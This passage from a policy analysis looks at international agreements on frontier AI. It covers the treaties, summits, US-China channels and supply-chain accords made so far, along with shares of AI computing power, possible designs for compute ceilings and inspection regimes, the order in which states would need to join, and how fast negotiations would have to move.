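Parties to the treaty must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, assess the risks and give people a way to complain. These duties apply fully only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's rules or take other "appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available outside the developer. A company could therefore train a dangerous model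 without being covered by the treaty.

The choice over private companies is the best example of a reluctant state weakening an AI agreement. American officials, who took part in the talks as observers, pressed to limit the treaty to the public sector. Every party can use the resulting compromise, including those that wanted to bind companies. Gilligan's argument suggests that an exception for the United States alone would have left the other parties' obligations intact. If the United States never ratifies, the others will have gained nothing from the concession, much as happened with ammunition in the Arms Trade Treaty.

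The European Union's AI Act goes much further, though it is EU legislation, not a treaty. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever they are based. The 27 member states wanted these rules and already had institutions that could adopt them by majority vote. However, the Act reaches American and Chinese developers only because they want to sell in Europe, and it does not cover models they use only at home.

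### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. All UN members can take part in the dialogue, so its breadth and coverage are as large as possible. The panel's job is to summarise research without prescribing policy. Governments exchange views in the dialogue but do not negotiate commitments, and its co-chairs write a summary. Neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI.

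The United States opposed even this, voting against the panel's membership in February 2026. The Assembly approved the membership by 117 votes to 2.

Chayes and Chayes would warn against judging such arrangements too early, since the ozone regime started just as modestly. But governments agreed on a measurable cut in CFCs two years later, and they have not taken a comparable step on AI in the three years since Bletchley.

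### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between only the United States and China could cover most frontier developers. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described that week's talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI. Officials from both governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but nothing lasting came of it.

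The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The American and Chinese governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Their accounts differ slightly. The United States promised the next exchange "by November" and China promised it "in November" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American statement also calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

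Neither statement defines what counts as an incident or requires a government to report one. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier agreements of this kind were more specific. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents sets out when a state must warn others and what it must tell them, and the 1963 agreement on the Moscow–Washington hotline specified the cable route and the equipment at each end.

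A channel can be useful even if it commits governments to little. If an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. Both governments would benefit, so they would need no penalties to keep the channel open. They might be slow to use it, though, because reporting an incident would reveal what their companies' models can do and how poorly the companies control them. Existing hotlines have also failed when one side did not want to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

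ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the working-level contacts might prevent future problems from escalating. That is a reasonable assessment of the AI channel too, if officials settle how it will work.

### Humans and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has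 explained how this will work.

The understanding goes slightly beyond what the United States and China had already accepted. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the understanding extends this principle to other major military actions. But a 2012 Pentagon directive already required autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise human judgement over the use of force. The word "major" could also exclude most of the military uses of AI that worry critics, such as a drone that selects its own targets.

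The two governments' behaviour in larger forums is more revealing. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed principles affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China declined. In November, by Løvold's account, the United States also joined Russia in blocking legal rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The United States was evidently willing to endorse the principle but not to negotiate a rule that would bind it.

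### The supply-chain accord

The United States has made its most detailed AI agreements with its partners. In December 2025 it started Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* presents reliable supply chains as indispensable to members' economic security.

Some of the members signed a further accord, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Reports differ on whether nine or ten countries signed, but the US State Department's list of ten is the better guide. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten are: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) gives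 the same list. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) gives a total of nine, citing the Financial Times. The missing country is Singapore, which Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, did not include when he named the partners to the Financial Times, according to RYT9's summary of the interview (2026).

The ten governments agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and infrastructure that need protection. The technology includes software, materials and manufacturing know-how, and the infrastructure includes ports, power networks and data systems. The governments also called for stronger enforcement of national rules that keep such assets out of hostile hands, and proposed five working groups.

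The accord could change what some governments do, but it is unclear by how much. The United States and Japan already restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, so the accord probably requires less of them than of members with weaker controls. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much money the United States had committed. The State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but the announcement does not show that the money was appropriated. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the programme's public listing showed estimated funding of $0.

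The first ten signatories also did not include two important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. Both take part in the wider Pax Silica group, which Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts as 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the accord a week later.

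Above all, the accord does not limit AI development by its members. A government could carry out the San Francisco Declaration in full and still let its companies train any model. The accord's restrictions are aimed at outsiders, and one proposed working group would cover policies that favour innovation. When 35 countries signed a related declaration on AI opportunity in June, Helberg promoted it as a pro-growth alternative to restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

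### Are the small-group commitments deeper?

| Instrument | Parties | Frontier developers covered | Binding? | Main change required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | American and Chinese | No | Study risks together |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Mostly American, a few Chinese | No | Publish safety rules and hold back models that exceed the company's own limits |
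| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Open to members and others | American, if the US ratifies | Yes, once in force | Protect human rights, mainly when governments use AI |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 | Chinese | No | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 | American and Chinese | No | Nothing specific |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2026 | All UN members | American and Chinese | No | Exchange views |
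| US–China incident channel, 2026 | 2 | American and Chinese | No | Set up a channel, on terms not yet public |
| Military understanding, 2026 | 2 | American and Chinese | No | Keep humans involved in major military actions |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 | American | No | Protect supply chains from outsiders |

The small groups' commitments are more specific than those of the big summits, and some have led to practical work. For example, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network, which does not include China, has carried out joint tests of models. Agreeing on test methods would probably have been harder among 80 governments. But none of these groups has required a developer to stop or delay anything, which is the kind of depth that matters for a limit on frontier AI.

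The two-party agreements are among the vaguest, though they should be the deepest if large numbers were the main obstacle. This does not refute a tradeoff between breadth and depth, because the two parties are rivals and would find it hard to verify each other's promises. The supply-chain accord is better evidence, since its signatories are mostly friendly and China had no say in the text. They still chose not to limit their own companies, and Chinese reluctance can't explain why. The absence of the United States in Paris made no visible difference either.

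A simpler explanation is that neither leading state has yet wanted international limits. As long as that holds, a broad agreement would be hardly any shallower than a narrow one. In the earlier emissions example, if all five states would accept only a 5 percent cut, a smaller group would cut no deeper, and each state that left would reduce the total cut.

International commitments on frontier AI so far mostly don't test the tradeoff between breadth and depth. Governments have not proposed a demanding limit on frontier AI to a large group of states and then seen reluctant states weaken it. The closest case is the Council of Europe treaty, where the tradeoff did appear, but over human rights rules for companies rather than limits on the most capable models.

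### What Washington and Beijing object to

The American government objects mainly to obligations. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Roytburg observes that this public position does not fully match the administration's private diplomacy, since Bessent was proposing the incident mechanism in the same week as the UN speech. The two are easier to reconcile than they look, because a notification mechanism does not regulate anyone's models.

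China objects mainly to exclusive membership. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed "small circles" or divide along ideological lines, according to a Yicai report (2026). Mao had made a similar point in June, in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the accord a blockade and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation for everyone.

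Much of this objection is about access to technology. Roytburg describes looser American controls on chip exports as one of Xi's top requests at the September summit. In July, China also launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. One of its founders, Pakistan, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Whatever China's motives, many developing countries have reason to share this concern, because rules that only a few rich companies can meet could leave those countries dependent on the companies.

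Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. That is more encouraging than Trump's language, but it doesn't commit China to anything specific. Nobody has yet offered China an agreement with binding limits that is open to every country, so we shouldn't conclude that it would accept one.

In August the US State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of its June declaration to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). This could make each group more united, but it could also make it harder to reach any agreement that covers both the United States and China. A text that met both objections would have to be open to all countries and require little of them, like the New Delhi declaration.

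### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to try again in a medium-sized group, the G20. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of the technology. The compact would also cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

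The G20 is a sensible size for an agreement on frontier AI. Its members include the United States, China, the European Union, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, which together are home to nearly all frontier developers. But they adopt joint texts by consensus, and those texts are not legally binding. Britain has not yet passed a dedicated AI law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

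Trump and Xi could probably endorse human control without changing any policy, since both have already endorsed it in some form. Disclosure would add more if the G20 defined which incidents governments must report and how quickly. The two leading states have not yet done this in public. Independent checks would be the deepest part of the compact if they applied before a company released a model and the inspectors did not answer to that company. As of early December, Britain had proposed that the compact cover these subjects but had not proposed these obligations.

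## Who would have to join a binding limit on frontier AI, and in what order?

A binding limit on frontier AI would need the United States and China from the start, because companies in those two countries train nearly all of the most capable models. It would need the main chip suppliers, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, at about the same time, since they largely determine who else can train such models. Most other states could join later.

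### Who holds frontier capacity?

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates these shares from customs and production records. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the bank MUFG that draws partly on Epoch's data, gives the United States 75 percent, China 15 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent.

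Training frontier models is even more concentrated. In Dror Poleg's chart of the models in an Epoch AI database, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used. But Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. An agreement could therefore cover almost every current frontier developer and still miss many chips that a new developer could use.

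The American government also has authority over some computing power outside its borders. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its facilities is enough to establish government control. Washington could order an American company to obey a limit at a data centre in Malaysia, but it would need Malaysia's permission to send inspectors there.

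Chip production has the fewest participants. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia.

### What would two, five or ten jurisdictions cover?

| Members | Share of AI computing power | Frontier developers | Chip supply |
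|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 82% | Nearly all | Most chip design, but little of the most advanced production |
| Those two, the EU, Taiwan and South Korea | About 87% | Nearly all | Also most advanced production, memory and the Dutch machines it needs |
| Those five, Japan, Britain, India, the UAE and Malaysia | Perhaps 90–95% | Nearly all | Also Japanese equipment and materials |

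The first share comes from Epoch's figures. The other two are rough estimates that assume the EU has just under 5 percent and many countries share the rest. Expanding from two members to ten adds at most 18 percentage points of coverage. The better reason to include the next few jurisdictions is that they control what everyone else can buy.

A binding limit on frontier AI might need more than the 90 percent coverage that was enough for the agreement on computer tariffs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many in about three hours.

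Stanford HAI puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If an outsider had 1 percent of that in one place, it could reach the proposed ceiling in under two hours and exceed it a thousandfold in about ten weeks. The size of the largest uncovered data centre therefore matters more than the total share of capacity outside the agreement.

### How long would that coverage last?

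Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft agreement would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If that estimate holds, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about two chips after two years, and to less than one after three, to keep catching models of the same ability. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training.

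The world's stock of AI chips is growing too. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If outsiders kept the same 18 percent share and training costs kept falling by a factor of three each year, what outsiders could achieve with their chips would grow about tenfold each year. That growth might slow somewhat, since Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales have grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year since 2024. A limit that stopped research at the leading companies would probably also slow the fall in training costs, because outsiders learn from what those companies publish.

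Once a developer has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no member that joins later can withdraw it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded their ceiling by mid-2025, many of them openly available. They accept that governments can't stop people using these models and propose limiting only further large-scale training of them. That limit would not help if somebody released a model that was already dangerous, so an agreement would have to cover every developer able to build such a model before any of them built one.

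An agreement between the United States and China would still cover roughly 84 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2031, based on the assumptions in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The forecast assumes that China will have about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent, which leaves about 69 percent for the United States. But it does not assume a binding limit, which would give companies a new reason to build in countries that had not joined. Large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe already add up to almost 24 gigawatts.

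### Which limits would have to be the same for everyone?

| Limit | Uniform? | Problem with a reluctant state | What if one capable developer is outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a ceiling | Yes | It can demand a higher ceiling for everyone | Fails if a single model could endanger every country |
| National quotas of computing power | No | It can exaggerate its needs | Weakened in proportion to the outsider's capacity |
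| Licences for developers | Partly, if states apply a common standard | Its regulator may be lax | Members can still keep unlicensed models out of their markets |
| Staged deadlines | No | It may use extra time to catch up | Buys only the time the outsider needs to catch up |

The tradeoff between breadth and depth in Downs and colleagues' 1998 model applies most directly to a ceiling on training compute. If the United States would accept a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations and China would accept nothing below 10²⁶, an agreement that needed both countries would have to set the ceiling at 10²⁶, allowing everyone ten times as much training compute as the lower ceiling.

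Quotas and staged deadlines allow Gilligan's solution, in which a reluctant state gets a lighter limit and the others keep theirs. But his model assumes that every state is better off whenever another pollutes less. Rivals in AI may care more about who is ahead. The American government might prefer no limit to one that gave China two extra years of training, even if China would have trained more without the limit. Tailored terms are therefore harder to agree on for AI than for pollution, at least between the two leaders. They could work better for countries with little frontier capacity, which might get a later deadline for declaring small data centres.

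Licensing is more flexible because governments could agree on tests that every frontier model must pass and let each national regulator carry them out. A state with weak regulation would then undermine the standard without changing its wording, so the agreement would also need a way to inspect the regulators.

Whether one outsider defeats the purpose depends on the harm the limit is meant to prevent. If governments want fewer AI-assisted cyberattacks, covering most developers helps even if some stay out. If they fear that a single uncontrollable system could kill everyone, safety becomes a weakest-link good, like smallpox eradication, which one outsider can defeat. Even then, an incomplete agreement can gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement without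 global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

### An American-Chinese core

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI much better than humans at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts its development, possibly for decades. They consider both countries essential because frontier development is centred there, and they think the two could attract or pressure nearly every other country to join.

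The United States and China would form an executive council on which each had a veto. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 10²⁴ ceiling is demanding, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times as much computation. Other states could join and recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them, so admitting a reluctant state would not loosen the limit.

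The draft also describes a possible path to this agreement:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, while other countries begin to take part.
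4. The full agreement takes effect.

In autumn 2026, Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel and an understanding on military AI. These have some features of the first two steps, but the two governments have not agreed to notify each other of training runs.

A serious weakness is that the two most important members could each block an inspection of a suspected secret site on their own territory, because the draft requires the council's consensus for such inspections. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and the draft gives them all the information that inspectors collect. It also allows "Protective Actions" against violators, from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

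Those threats might deter a small state, but neither nuclear power could easily threaten to bomb the other's data centres. The more credible penalty is that if one resumed training, the other would too, much like the return to high tariffs in Downs and colleagues' model. That would deter cheating only if each side could detect a violation before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

### Chips as a reason to join

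Under the same draft, only members could own or operate large groups of AI chips, and they would stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members could keep using AI for permitted purposes. These rules resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions but could be more powerful, because hardly any country can make advanced AI chips, whereas countries outside the Protocol could still make their own CFCs. Exclusion would therefore deny outsiders a benefit of membership and most of their ability to ignore the limit.

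A coalition of chip-supplying countries could try a binding limit without waiting for China. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could limit their own developers and sell chips only to countries that accepted the same limit. Some of them already cooperate on supply chains through Pax Silica.

China would have reason to treat such an offer as an attempt to contain it, and might put more money into its own chip industry instead of joining. In the short term it would struggle to replace foreign chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates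 that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

A chip embargo would leave China with the chips it already has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. An embargo could therefore keep China from catching up but could not force it to stop training.

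Chips might work better as a reward for China. Looser export controls were reportedly one of Xi's main requests at the September summit, so the United States could offer them in return for a verified limit. It would give up part of its lead by doing so, and it could not easily recover the chips if China later left the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention a possible safeguard, chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries for the chips to keep working. Governments would have to develop and test such locks before relying on them.

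### A treaty through the United Nations

Others prefer to start with every country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. As of 5 December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such treaty.

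A UN process would let every state help write the rules, including those that the American-Chinese draft would leave without a vote. It also suits prohibitions that require most countries to give up nothing, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which governments without such weapons can easily accept.

A treaty could include nearly every UN member and still fail to limit frontier AI. If every country except the United States and China joined, it would cover about 18 percent of AI computing power and hardly any frontier developers. If negotiators waited for both countries to join, each could insist on weaker terms.

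Supporters can reply that the General Assembly could adopt a text by vote, setting a standard that the United States and China might accept later. This argument is reasonable for a ban on particular uses of AI, since public disapproval may restrain even governments that don't join. It is weaker for a limit on training, which needs inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the same weakness, since no nuclear-armed state has joined.

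### Who should join first?

Downs and colleagues advise founders to start with the most willing states and admit others as their preferences change. For frontier AI, this could produce a strict agreement that limits almost nothing, because a government without a frontier developer gives up little by supporting a ban. The order in which states join should depend more on their capacity to develop frontier AI than on their enthusiasm for limiting it.

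The United States and China would have to accept the limit together, since neither is likely to stop while the other continues. Taiwan, the EU (for the Netherlands), South Korea and Japan should join at the same time or within months, before companies could order chips for data centres elsewhere. Including Taiwan would be diplomatically difficult because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent in which Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

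Countries that host large data centres or plan to build them, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, should join next. Suppliers could make joining a condition of further chip deliveries. The remaining states could join over several years, as long as members tracked chip sales to them. Waiting much longer would be risky if training became efficient enough for more countries to build frontier models with the chips they had.

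The entry-into-force clause could enforce part of this order. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by states with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, but a similar threshold for computing power would not guarantee that China took part. By Epoch's figures, the United States could block any threshold above 28 percent by staying out, while China could block only a threshold above 90 percent. Negotiators would do better to name the countries that must ratify. They should keep the list short, because the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and still isn't in force.

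### Is there enough time?

Moser and Rose found that regional trade agreements took 28 months on average to negotiate, and AI could change a great deal in that time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. *TasteVal* measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human expert on each task.

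The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 5.0 months) since December 2025.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth over 28 months |
|---|---|---|
| Research efficiency, central estimate | 3 months | About 650 times |
| Research efficiency, slow end of the range | 5 months | About 50 times |
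| World AI computing capacity | 7 months | 16 times |
| Quality of the models' final results in TasteVal | 14.6 months | Nearly 4 times |

The first row should not be taken as a forecast. The fast trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks, all designed to give quick feedback. Choosing experiments efficiently is also only one part of AI research, and the models' final results improved much more slowly.

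The 28-month figure is also an uncertain guide because it comes from tariff deals among willing partners and excludes preparatory talks and ratification. Governments negotiated the landmine ban in 11 months and START I in nine years. These durations show only that negotiators should expect the technology to change substantially before they finish, so a limit based on today's models could be out of date when it takes effect.

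Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, a calculation they call naive. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A negotiation that began in December 2026 and lasted 28 months would end in April 2029, after the new median date.

### How could governments save time?

A fixed term might help, since agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate in the study by Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff. A ceiling on training computation that expired after two years would also oblige governments to reconsider the number once more efficient training had made it less meaningful. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would after two years allow models that would take nine times as much computation to train today.

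The drawback is that developers could spend the second year buying chips and preparing to race when the ceiling expired. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. To keep up with changing technology, the head of the inspection body could alter the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council extended it. An agreement with no expiry date would probably protect better against a last-minute race, but governments would negotiate much harder over one that is so difficult to leave.

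Governments could save time after the negotiations by applying the treaty provisionally, before they ratify it, as they did with the GATT for its entire existence. START I entered into force 40 months after it was signed, which would be a long time to leave frontier training unrestricted. But a government can usually end provisional application quickly, and an American president who imposed binding limits on companies without Congress might face a legal challenge.

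Inspectors could start work before the monitoring system is complete. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years to find the rest. The early dates are realistic only if governments have already located the big sites, which they could begin doing now without a treaty.

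Governments could also pass domestic laws before negotiating an international limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that American developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress could require this without China's consent, and the rule would cover most of the leading developers.

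If Chinese developers did not wait, each pause could shrink American companies' lead. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts that lead at six to nine months, so two 90-day pauses could use up six months of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the overall loss of speed might be small or zero, because the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power. That advantage would be smaller if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

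A domestic law could also weaken the American position in later talks. If the United States had already slowed down, China could benefit without promising anything. In the climate bargaining experiment, low emitters seemed to cut less when high emitters promised more. Congress could reduce this problem by making the first pauses short and tying longer ones to a matching Chinese rule. China would then have a reason to reciprocate, provided each government could check that the other's companies were pausing.
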